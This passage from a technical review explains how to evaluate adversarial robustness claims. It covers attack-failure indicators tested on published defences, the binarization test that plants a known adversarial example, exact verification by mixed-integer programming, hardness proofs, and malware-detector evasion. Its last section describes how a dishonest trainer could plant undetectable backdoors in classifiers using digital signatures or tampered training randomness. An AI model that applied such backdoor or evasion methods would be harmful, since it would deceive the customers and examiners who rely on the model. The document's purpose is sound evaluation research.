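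4. Check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. Apply the matching fix and repeat the attack on the affected inputs.
5. If there are no more flags but the attack still fails, run it without a budget on a small subset. If it fails on even one input, change the loss.

A subset of ten inputs is enough to detect a fault that affects most inputs, such as a rounding step. A fault that affects 5% of inputs would affect none of the ten about 60% of the time.

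The last two fixes in the table require human judgement, because someone has to work out which part of the defence the attack ignores or why optimising its loss doesn't lead to an adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this and call the protocol semi-automated. BPDA also requires some judgement, because the identity function approximates some components poorly.

### Seven defences and two controls

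Pintor and colleagues tested the protocol on seven published defences. They repeated each original evaluation on 100 test inputs, recorded the flags and then applied the fixes. The percentages in the second column are shares of inputs, and the fractions refer to the subset of ten.

| Model | Flags in the original evaluation | Robust accuracy before | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients; unconstrained failure 10/10 | 95% | 1% |
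| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions 10/10; silent success 23%; incomplete optimisation 11%; unconstrained failure 4/10 | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions 10/10; silent success 33%; incomplete optimisation 90% | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Incomplete optimisation 100%; unconstrained failure 3/10 | 48% | 0% |
| Yu and colleagues' detector, one part | Incomplete optimisation 74%; transfer failure 6%; unconstrained failure 8/10 | 77% | 1% |
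| JPEG compression, transferred attack | Transfer failure 78% | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation 100%; unconstrained failure 10/10 | 75% | 3% |
| Undefended network (control) | None | 0% | – |
| Adversarially trained network (control) | None | 48% | – |

They also ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR on the seven defences. It often needed no repair, but on distillation the cross-entropy version left 99% accuracy, more than the original attack did. On the k-winners-take-all network, Auto-PGD left 35% with cross-entropy and 28% with DLR, compared with 9% after the fixes. Every run that left accuracy more than ten points above the repaired result, including these three, raised at least one flag.

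This is good evidence that the indicators detect the faults they were built for. It is weaker evidence about new faults, because Pintor and colleagues chose six of the seven defences knowing that the original evaluations were wrong. The two controls also provide little evidence about false alarms. An indicator that wrongly flagged 60% of sound evaluations would still pass both 16% of the time.

Some flags remained after the fixes. The repaired attack on the k-winners-take-all network was still making progress on 6% of inputs when it stopped, and it failed on two of ten inputs even with no limit on the perturbation size. These flags correctly suggested that the measured accuracy of 9% was too high, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced this defence's accuracy almost to zero.

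Silent success accounted for a large part of this network's apparent robustness. In an earlier version of the paper, where the starting figure was different, Pintor and colleagues applied the fixes one at a time. Returning the best point alone lowered robust accuracy from 58.2% to 36.4%, and averaging gradients over nearby points lowered it to 6.4%. On a loss surface this jagged, an attack can easily step onto an adversarial example and off it again.

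Silent success is harder to interpret for the random transformations. The model makes new random choices at every point on the path, so a long path gives it many chances to misclassify the input by chance. Counting any such mistake as a success fixes the code, but it also makes it easier for the attack to succeed. This randomness may also explain why 33% of inputs showed silent success when only 32% had resisted the attack.

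The paper is inconsistent in two places. The main text lists the ensemble's lack of convergence as transfer failure, while the table correctly lists it as incomplete optimisation. The budget for the MNIST model is 0.5 in the main text and 0.3 in the appendix. This difference affects the distillation result, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to erase every digit, so a fall to 1% would be much less surprising.

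The convergence figures also conflict. According to the appendix, the attack on the random transformations took ten steps, so any progress should have given a score of 1. But its average score is 0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.019, as would result from one input scoring 0.062 and nine scoring zero. Yet the table reports flags on 90% of inputs. For the undefended control, the mean and standard deviation imply that at least one of ten inputs was above the 1% threshold, but the table shows no flag. The shares of flagged inputs are therefore less reliable than the robust accuracies. The falls in robust accuracy still hold, because a successful attack needs no indicator to confirm it.

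### JPEG compression

One of the seven defences compresses each image as a JPEG before the network classifies it, to try to remove the adversarial change. Pintor and colleagues added a second component, a reverse sigmoid layer, which other researchers had designed to stop attackers from copying a model through its outputs. This layer distorts the network's outputs and makes its gradients misleading.

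Running PGD directly on this model caused an error because JPEG compression is not differentiable, and this triggered the indicator for unavailable gradients. As in the original evaluation, DeepFool was then run on the network without the compression. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, so its images lie only just on the wrong side, and a little compression can push them back. The complete defence had a robust accuracy of 74% on these images.

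Stronger attacks on the same surrogate did not solve the problem. Images transferred from Auto-PGD left 51% accuracy with cross-entropy and 70% with DLR, and both runs raised the flag for transfer failure. Pintor and colleagues then used BPDA for the compression and the reverse sigmoid, and ran PGD to make the wrong prediction as confident as possible. Robust accuracy fell to 1%. (Their text gives 0.01%, but the table lists accuracies as fractions, and its entry is 0.01.)

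The 85% accuracy is listed under the direct attack in the table but under the transferred DeepFool attack in the appendix. The 78% rate of transfer failure cannot be a share of all 100 inputs, because an input can raise this flag only if the complete defence still classifies it correctly, and it did so for only 74. Neither problem changes the diagnosis. But the added layer limits the conclusion, because the experiment broke a combination of two defences and did not measure the robustness of JPEG compression alone.

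### Deep neural rejection

Deep neural rejection adds a class for suspicious inputs. It feeds features from several internal layers of a trained network to support vector machines and combines their scores. If the result looks unlike any normal class, the model rejects the input. Four of its designers were among the seven researchers who developed the indicators, and they say nobody had previously found a flaw in its evaluation.

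The original attack was PGD with 50 steps along the raw gradient. When Pintor and colleagues repeated it, the attack did not converge on any of the 100 inputs, and without a budget it failed on all ten inputs tested. It sometimes got stuck in the rejection class. The indicators thus pointed to two problems, slow progress and a loss that did not account for rejection. Fixing both lowered robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

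The experiment does not show how much each fix contributed. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reached 2% without special treatment of the rejection class, so better steps may have been enough. The attack was still improving on 3% of inputs.

With the DLR loss, Auto-PGD left the model with 20% accuracy and failed on two of ten inputs even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The indicator flagged this failure but did not identify its cause, which Pintor and colleagues found by reading the model's scores themselves. The support vector machines use a radial basis function kernel, which gives low scores to any input far from the training data. All the class scores then become nearly equal, which made the denominator of DLR so small that the loss stopped guiding the attack.

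### Malware and speech

Pintor and colleagues also tried the indicators outside image classification, on an attack against MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and decides whether it is malware. The attack changed the structure of 100 malicious programs without changing what they did, and MalConv still detected 26% of them. The indicators flagged unavailable gradients, silent success on 12% of programs, and failure without a budget on three of ten. The suggested repairs were to use BPDA for the final sigmoid function and to return the best point. The paper reports no accuracy after these repairs, so this case shows that the indicators can find faults in another field, but not how much those faults affected the result.

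Bytes have no meaningful distance between them, so the check for unstable predictions instead sampled nearby points in MalConv's embedding space and converted them back to bytes.

The indicators flagged nothing in the other two tests. In one, the attack added new objects to Android apps to evade Drebin, a linear malware detector. Drebin's accuracy was 58% with five added objects and zero with 25. Because Drebin is linear, following its gradient should work well, so 58% is probably close to the true accuracy for five additions. In the other test, the attack altered spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is over time, to fool a network that recognises four spoken words. Pintor and colleagues converted the altered spectrograms back to sound and checked that the attack still worked. Accuracy fell from 99% to zero, so this test shows little about how well the indicators detect failed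 attacks.

### The flags on six robust models

Pintor and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD with a budget of 8/255 on six models with published claims of robustness, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. For all six, the only flag that appeared was the one for unconstrained attack failure.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Failed without a budget | Robust accuracy, DLR | Failed without a budget |
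|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | 90% | 10/10 | 90% | 10/10 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 59% | 4/10 | 55% | 3/10 |
| Pruning | 62% | 4/10 | 57% | 4/10 |
| Weight perturbation | 62% | 4/10 | 59% | 3/10 |
| Margin maximisation | 47% | 2/10 | 49% | 2/10 |
| Data augmentation | 64% | 4/10 | 65% | 5/10 |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that all these evaluations are unreliable. The flags prove that the attack missed adversarial examples, because some must exist when the perturbation size is unlimited. But the missed examples may all lie farther than 8/255 from the input, where they would not affect the reported robust accuracy.

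An attack without a budget also searches inputs that a bounded attack can't reach. Adversarial training shapes the loss only near the training images, and a run without projection soon leaves that region. It can even leave the range of valid pixel values, since the appendix's version skips the projection. The loss surface outside that region may be flat or misleading even if the gradients inside the budget are sound. A comparable case is the MNIST network from the previous section, where the gradient attacks missed some adversarial examples but the best attack overestimated robust accuracy only slightly.

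The adversarially trained control raised no such flag, but the difference could come from either the networks or the attack. Pintor and colleagues attacked the control with ordinary PGD, using 100 steps of size 0.03, and the other six networks with Auto-PGD. Running the same PGD on all seven would have separated these explanations. Ten inputs is also a small sample. If an attack fails on four of ten, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

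Pintor and colleagues did not follow up the flags with an attack that lowered the accuracy of these six models. For five of them, the flag is a good reason to try other losses and gradient-free attacks, but weak evidence that the reported accuracy is far off. The confidence-calibrated model is more suspicious because its reported accuracy of 90% is at least 25 points above the others, and the attack failed on every input even with no limit on the change.

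### When no flag appears

Pintor and colleagues compare their protocol to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot prove that a program has none. For example, PGD from the original input misses the adversarial example within the budget on the toy classifier with the extra unit, and none of the six indicators would detect this failure. The gradient at the original input is non-zero, and the loss changes smoothly nearby. The attack soon reaches a corner and stops improving, discards no adversarial example on the way, and uses no surrogate. Without a budget, it would succeed by continuing in the same direction.

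The same could happen on a real network with imbalanced gradients. On Ma and colleagues' adversarial interpolation network, robust accuracy under PGD levelled off at about twice the value under AutoAttack, yet PGD succeeded on every image when the perturbation size was unlimited. Pintor and colleagues did not test the indicators on this network, but the indicators would probably have missed this overestimate, one of the largest in the field.

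In a later study, *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) nevertheless treated the absence of flags as strong evidence that an attack had worked. They asked whether larger networks are easier to attack. Earlier papers had disagreed, possibly because PGD had failed on some of the networks. They trained three types of network at ten widths each and attacked them on 1,000 test images, using PGD with an ℓ2 budget. The wider networks were more robust. None of the six indicators raised a flag, and AutoAttack showed the same trend.

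Gupta and colleagues, five of whom had also worked on the indicators, conclude that known attack failures do not explain the greater robustness of wide networks. The AutoAttack results are better evidence for this than the fact that no indicator was triggered. The team trained the networks for 1,000 epochs with cross-entropy, which can make a network very confident, and rounding can then remove part of a gradient without making it zero. The indicators would not detect this, but AutoAttack also uses losses computed from the logits. An estimate of how steeply the class scores can change near test images was consistent with the attack results for two of the three types. This estimate also relies on gradients at sampled points, so it isn't fully independent of the attacks.

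### Loss curves and gradient alignment

The indicators measure how well an attack ran. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tested whether the attack's path can also be used to judge the model's robustness. It used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and compared three copies of a small network, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The accuracy tests used 20 steps of PGD from three starts. The path measurements used one run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images.

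| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves at a budget of 0.1, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. This is expected, because their robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points at that budget, compared with 60 points at 0.2. The study concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate robust models from weaker ones, but its data support a narrower point, that a curve recorded at one budget does not predict robustness at a larger one. A useful test of the broader claim would have compared the curves at 0.2.

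The abstract also describes the gradient alignment of the two networks as similar, but the cosine between successive gradients at the start of the attack averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The network with lower alignment was more robust, so low alignment alone does not show that a network is weak. It could, however, mean that PGD overestimates this network's robustness, and the study did not test this with AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack.

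The third measurement, the step at which each image is first misclassified, is the study's preferred one because it separated the three networks most clearly. Part of that separation is automatic, because the images never misclassified in the 20 steps are the ones that count towards robust accuracy. The measurement therefore partly repeats the result it is supposed to explain. It also depends on the attack. If PGD follows a misleading gradient, images take longer to be misclassified, and the network looks more robust than it is.

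## Testing an attack where an adversarial example is known to exist

Some weak attacks trigger none of the warning signs or indicators. An active test runs the attack on a case where an adversarial example is known to exist, so if the attack finds none, the attack is at fault. For text, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found such cases by brute force, which is infeasible for images. Zimmermann and colleagues instead plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the defence and check whether the original attack finds it. For small networks, exact verification also provides known answers, because it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

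### The binarization test

The test keeps every layer of the network except the last, which turns internal features into logits. The evaluator then does the following for each test image.

1. Draw 999 random points from inside the budget and one from a corner of it, where every pixel value has changed by exactly ε. The inner points stay at least 5% of ε away from the edge.
2. Pass these points and the original image through the unchanged layers and record their features.
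3. Train a new linear layer on the features, with class 0 for the original image and the inner points and class 1 for the corner point. Skip the image if the layer can't separate the two classes perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits span the same range as the original network's. Otherwise an attack that fails on very large logits might do better here than on the real defence.
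5. Move the decision threshold close to the corner point.
6. Run the original attack on the modified network.
7. Try random points too, 400 in these experiments, and check whether any of them fools the modified network.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction. The modified network assigns the original image to class 0, which counts as correct, and the corner point to class 1. The corner point is exactly ε from the image, so the attacker may use it. The same is true of each corner point if the evaluator plants several. The two classes mean nothing to a person, but the attack only has to change the prediction.

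Suppose the features are simply the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the new layer has learned the direction of the corner point. Let d_j be the change to value j, and let s_j be +1 or −1 depending on which way that value moved in the corner point. The layer computes

score = Σ s_j d_j / (3072 ε)

The original image scores 0 and the corner point scores 1. The scores of the 999 inner points have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the highest is about 0.03. With the threshold at 0.5, random sampling has no realistic chance of succeeding, but FGSM succeeds in one step. A PGD run whose steps add up to only 0.9ε also succeeds, with a score of 0.9. If the evaluator raises the threshold to 0.999, this run fails, so the test detects that its steps were too short.

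More inner points also make the test harder, and more corner points make it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds on almost every image. If the attack never reaches that level, it fails the test. Otherwise, the evaluator compares its success with that of random sampling, and the attack passes only if it does much better.

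### Defences with detectors

For defences with detectors, the test has two versions. In the regular version, the evaluator redraws the corner point until the detector accepts it, so at least one undetected adversarial example exists. Some attacks, such as the one on Roth and colleagues' detector, also need a natural input from another class to imitate. For these attacks, the evaluator adds points from outside the budget that the detector accepts, and trains the new layer to put them in class 1.

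The detector was tuned for a different classification problem, so it may reject almost nothing in the regular test, and an attack that ignores it could pass. The inverted test reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find a misclassified input that the detector rejects. An attack must pass both tests. For example, if an attack always fools the classifier but ignores the detector, and the detector accepts 98% of its images, the attack scores 0.98 in the regular test and 0.02 in the inverted one.

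### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images and a pass mark of 0.95. The defences included thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all, mixup inference and Roth and colleagues' detector.

Two of these defences were previously unbroken. One was a training method from Sarkar and colleagues (2021), and the other was a detector from Yang and colleagues (2020) that analyses the network's internal activations.

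| Defence | Attack | Test score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Original | 0.04 | 60.15% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Repaired | 1.00 | 1% or less |
| Yang and colleagues | Original | 0.26 regular, 0.63 inverted | 99% |
| Yang and colleagues | New | 0.99 | Below 12% |

The low score for the first defence led to the discovery of an error in its evaluation code. The network contained batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics from the data, and the code let these statistics change during the attack. Freezing the statistics and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 broke the defence. The original attack on the detector had targeted only the classifier, while the new one also made the image's features resemble those of a natural image.

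In a third case, moving the threshold separated strong attacks from weak ones. The 2019 defence by Mustafa and colleagues had 32.32% robust accuracy under its original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the threshold moved towards the corner point, PGD and Auto-PGD scored lower on the test, while FAB still succeeded on every image.

### What a failed test implies

According to the paper's abstract, the stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. In the detailed results, however, four of these improved attacks scored below 0.95, although each had substantially lowered the defence's robust accuracy. An attack can therefore fail on the modified network and still succeed on the original one.

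One reason is that the planted example may be harder to find than the natural ones. It is a random corner with a decision threshold set close to it, while the original network may have large regions of misclassified inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a strong attack can fail a test that is tuned too aggressively. They think their four low scores could also mean that better attacks exist.

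The adversarial interpolation network shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. PGD failed the test, and it had overestimated the network's robust accuracy by a factor of two with few warning signs. The improved attack failed the test too, even though the evaluators had made it easier by planting ten corner points instead of one. PGD may have failed because it was weak, which would be a success for the active approach, or because this version of the test was too hard.

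Failing the test is therefore a reason to distrust an attack that found few adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that the defence is ineffective. The failure doesn't matter if the attack has already broken the defence. It is unknown how often a sound attack would fail the test, because all thirteen original evaluations were flawed.

### What a passed test implies

Two of the thirteen flawed evaluations passed the test. The original attack on EMPIR, the defence that takes a majority vote of three networks, moved each image away from the network's predicted class instead of the correct class. If the network had mistaken a cat for a dog, the attack could correct the mistake, and the evaluation then counted the image as robust. The test cannot reveal this error because the modified network never misclassifies the original image.

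The other was feature scattering, where random sampling fooled the modified network more than 75% of the time, even with 9,999 inner points. A high score on such an easy test is almost no evidence that the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that many more inner points would have made the test hard enough.

The test also replaces the last layer, so it can miss faults in the original layer. Because the new layer has only two classes, the test cannot reproduce a problem that depends on several wrong classes competing. An attack that uses the DLR loss has to be modified to run, because DLR needs at least three classes.

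If the original network doesn't end in a linear layer, the evaluator has to build a two-class version of whatever the network uses instead. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for an ensemble of output layers and for a network that compares features with a fixed prototype for each class. They expect this to be difficult or impossible for some other designs, such as classifiers based on generative models.

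Skipped images can bias the result. If the unchanged layers gave identical features for every point in the budget, the network would be perfectly robust, but no new layer could separate the corner point from the others, so the test would skip the image. With a random network, the corner point's features change from run to run, so it is no longer certain to be misclassified. Zhang and colleagues still found the test useful on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, where it correctly showed that the original attack was weak.

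Zimmermann and colleagues therefore describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a good evaluation. Even "necessary" is a little too strong, because four attacks failed the test and still broke the defences.

### Planted examples that strong attacks miss

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted adversarial examples to test verifiers, the programs that prove robustness, rather than attacks. Many verifiers run a quick attack before attempting a proof, so the planted examples had to be hard for attacks to find. Zhou and colleagues note that the examples planted in the binarization test were not designed to withstand strong attacks.

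Researchers trained 26 small networks, each with ten planted adversarial examples, on random inputs of 10 to 75 values. One part of the training loss made the network misclassify each planted example by a small margin. The other part was adversarial training with PGD, using up to 150 starts of 150 steps each, which removed the adversarial examples that PGD could find elsewhere. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted examples.

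These examples lie in tiny pockets. In one network with 25 input values and a budget of 0.5, the average distance from a planted example to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026. If the pocket were a cube reaching that far in every direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed region. An attack's failure to find it is weak evidence about whether the attack would find the adversarial examples of an ordinary network. A fair test therefore needs a known adversarial example that a good attack can reasonably be expected to find.

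The benchmark also exposed errors in three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, which reported proofs of robustness where a planted adversarial example existed. The first two shared a software library that handled some average-pooling layers wrongly. The cause in Marabou is unknown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a version of the benchmark among its tests. Every problem in that version has a counterexample, so a reported proof of robustness probably indicates a bug in the verifier.

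### Turning a network into a mixed-integer programme

Exact verification works because a network of rectified linear units is made of linear pieces. A mixed-integer programme is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake use one such variable, a, to record whether a unit is on. Let q be the unit's input, which lies between l < 0 and u > 0 throughout the budget, and let y be its output. The rule y = max(0, q) is then equivalent to

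y ≥ 0, y ≥ q, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ q − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal q. The solver minimizes the margin subject to the budget and to these constraints for every unit. A negative minimum gives an adversarial example, and a positive one proves that none exists within the budget.

The toy classifier with the extra unit has the margin

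m′(x) = 0.2 + 2(x₁ − 0.5) − (x₂ − 0.5) − 10 · max(0, x₁ − 0.52)

With a budget of 0.05, the unit's input lies between −0.07 and 0.03, so the unit can be off or on, and the solver checks both cases. With the unit off, the lowest margin is +0.05, at (0.45, 0.55), where PGD stopped. With it on, the solver finds the adversarial example that PGD missed, at (0.55, 0.55), where the margin reaches its lowest value of −0.05.

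With n such units there can be 2ⁿ cases, but solvers avoid checking most of them. Many units are always on or always off within the budget and need no whole-number variable. In one MNIST network trained for provable robustness, 121 of 4,804 units were undecided for an average image, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. In a PGD-trained network with the same architecture, 546 were undecided and the solver took 136 seconds. Reluplex, an earlier exact method, first solves the linear part of the problem and splits it into cases only when necessary, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains.

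### How far attacks are from the nearest adversarial example

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. They tested ten MNIST images, with all nine wrong classes for each, on a network with only 72 hidden units. Starting from the attack's result, they repeatedly halved the range of possible distances until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

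For ℓ∞ changes, the exact search improved on the attack by an average of 11.6% on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained copy of the network. In many cases the improvement was 30% or 40%, because the attack had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local optimum. A small first step towards the true nearest example fixed this, but random first steps hardly helped. Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one, and the averages exclude the unfinished searches.

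The same method gave evidence that adversarial training provides real robustness. On the 35 cases that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance to an adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, although the distance shrank in seven of them.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) made a much larger comparison, using about 2,250 images and nine small networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran six attacks plus random noise, kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found, and then computed the true minimum distance with the solver from Tjeng and colleagues' paper. On average, the attacks overestimated this distance by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A faster set of attack settings did about as well. These errors are smaller than those from 2017, possibly because Marro and Lombardi combined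 attacks and accepted any wrong class, though the networks also differed.

These results are reassuring about ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but they cover only cases a solver can handle. Marro and Lombardi excluded the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases where the solver did not find the exact minimum. Their networks had at most about 80,000 parameters and none of the components that commonly break attacks. Marro and Lombardi published the adversarial examples as a dataset, UG100, so others can compare new attacks with the true minimum.

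When an attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, the error affects measured robust accuracy only if the budget falls between the true distance and the attack's estimate. If the nearest adversarial example is at 0.038 and the attack finds one at 0.042, the attack fails at a budget of 0.040 but not at 0.050. Tjeng and colleagues saw this pattern in PGD, which nearly always succeeded on images whose nearest adversarial example was close and failed much more often as that distance approached the budget. They pointed out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have adversarial examples only near the edge of the allowed region. Zhou and colleagues later did something similar by planting adversarial examples that changed every input value by at least 98% of the budget.

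### Certified bounds as a bracket

For larger networks, a verifier may run out of time, or use a faster method that can prove robustness for some inputs but leaves others undecided. It can still limit how wrong an attack is. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Then

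certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best possible attack ≤ accuracy under the attack used

The attack can therefore overestimate robust accuracy by at most the difference between the two outer figures. The table shows some of the error rates from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, converted to accuracies. In the third column, an image counts as robust unless the solver found an adversarial example for it. Unless stated otherwise, the networks are small convolutional networks trained for provable robustness.

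| Network and budget | Accuracy under PGD | After the solver's search | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 89.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 74.21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% |
| MNIST, PGD training, 0.1 | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, 0.1 | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, residual network, 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

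The solver settled every image in the first four rows, so the true robust accuracy is known. PGD's error grew from 0.27 points at a budget of 0.1 to 9.76 points at 0.4, but each of these networks was trained for its own budget, so the budget was not the only difference. PGD's error was at least 0.77 and at most 1.08 points for the CIFAR-10 network, and at least 2.85 and at most 19.30 points for the network with one hidden layer.

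A wide bracket does not mean that the attack is weak, because the verifier may be to blame. The toy classifier with the extra unit shows both kinds of error. Its nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.4/9, or 0.044. PGD from the original input heads the wrong way and succeeds only once the budget exceeds 0.067. Interval arithmetic, a fast verification method, finds the lowest possible value of each term separately and adds them up. For budgets above 0.02 this gives

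margin ≥ 0.2 − 2ε − ε − 10(ε − 0.02) = 0.4 − 13ε

This proves robustness only up to a budget of 0.031. The bound is too pessimistic because it uses the lowest value of x₁ in one term and the highest in another. In Tjeng and colleagues' tests on small networks with ordinary training, the best bound from fast verifiers was less than half the true minimum distance for ℓ∞ changes.

The choice between fast, approximate bounds and slower, complete verification remains. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes verifiers in those terms.

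### Why no fast attack can always succeed

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of networks with rectified linear units is NP-complete. For such a problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found a gap in the part of the proof that claims a solution is quick to check. The original proof used an input as the proposed solution, without showing that its numbers could be written compactly. The corrected proof instead uses a list of which units are on, which leaves an ordinary linear problem. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard even for networks with two layers.

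Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within an ℓ∞ budget is NP-complete, and that proving none exists is correspondingly hard. The proof works because networks can compute logical formulas. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂", and 1 − x₁ computes "not x₁". One can therefore build a network that changes its prediction only if the input satisfies a given formula, so finding an adversarial example means finding an input that satisfies the formula.

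If no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve every NP-complete problem, as is usually assumed, then every fast attack misses adversarial examples on some networks. These are worst-case results about networks built to encode hard problems, so they do not show that trained networks are hard to attack. The small distance errors above suggest that many are not.

### An adversarial example that no efficient test can find

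*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the prediction for any input by changing the input slightly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

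Suppose an ideal training method always produced a perfectly robust classifier, and such a backdoor existed for it. The backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example for every input. An efficient attack always fails on the honest classifier, because that classifier has no adversarial examples. If the attack succeeded noticeably often on the backdoored one, it would distinguish the two, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. For the same reason, warning signs, indicators and the binarization test would have to give practically the same results for both classifiers. A correct and efficient verifier could never certify the backdoored classifier, so it would almost never certify the honest one, even though the honest one is robust.

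One way to plant a backdoor works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature, which might be hidden in the input's least significant digits. Finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would require forging a signature. This protects the backdoor only from examiners who query the classifier without reading its code, so it does not rule out a white-box attack.

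The stronger constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random rectified linear units. The first proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The second assumes that it is hard to find a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a random graph. Neither proof covers deep networks trained with PGD, and the perfectly robust training method is hypothetical. The result also requires someone to plant the backdoor deliberately, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such classifiers by accident.
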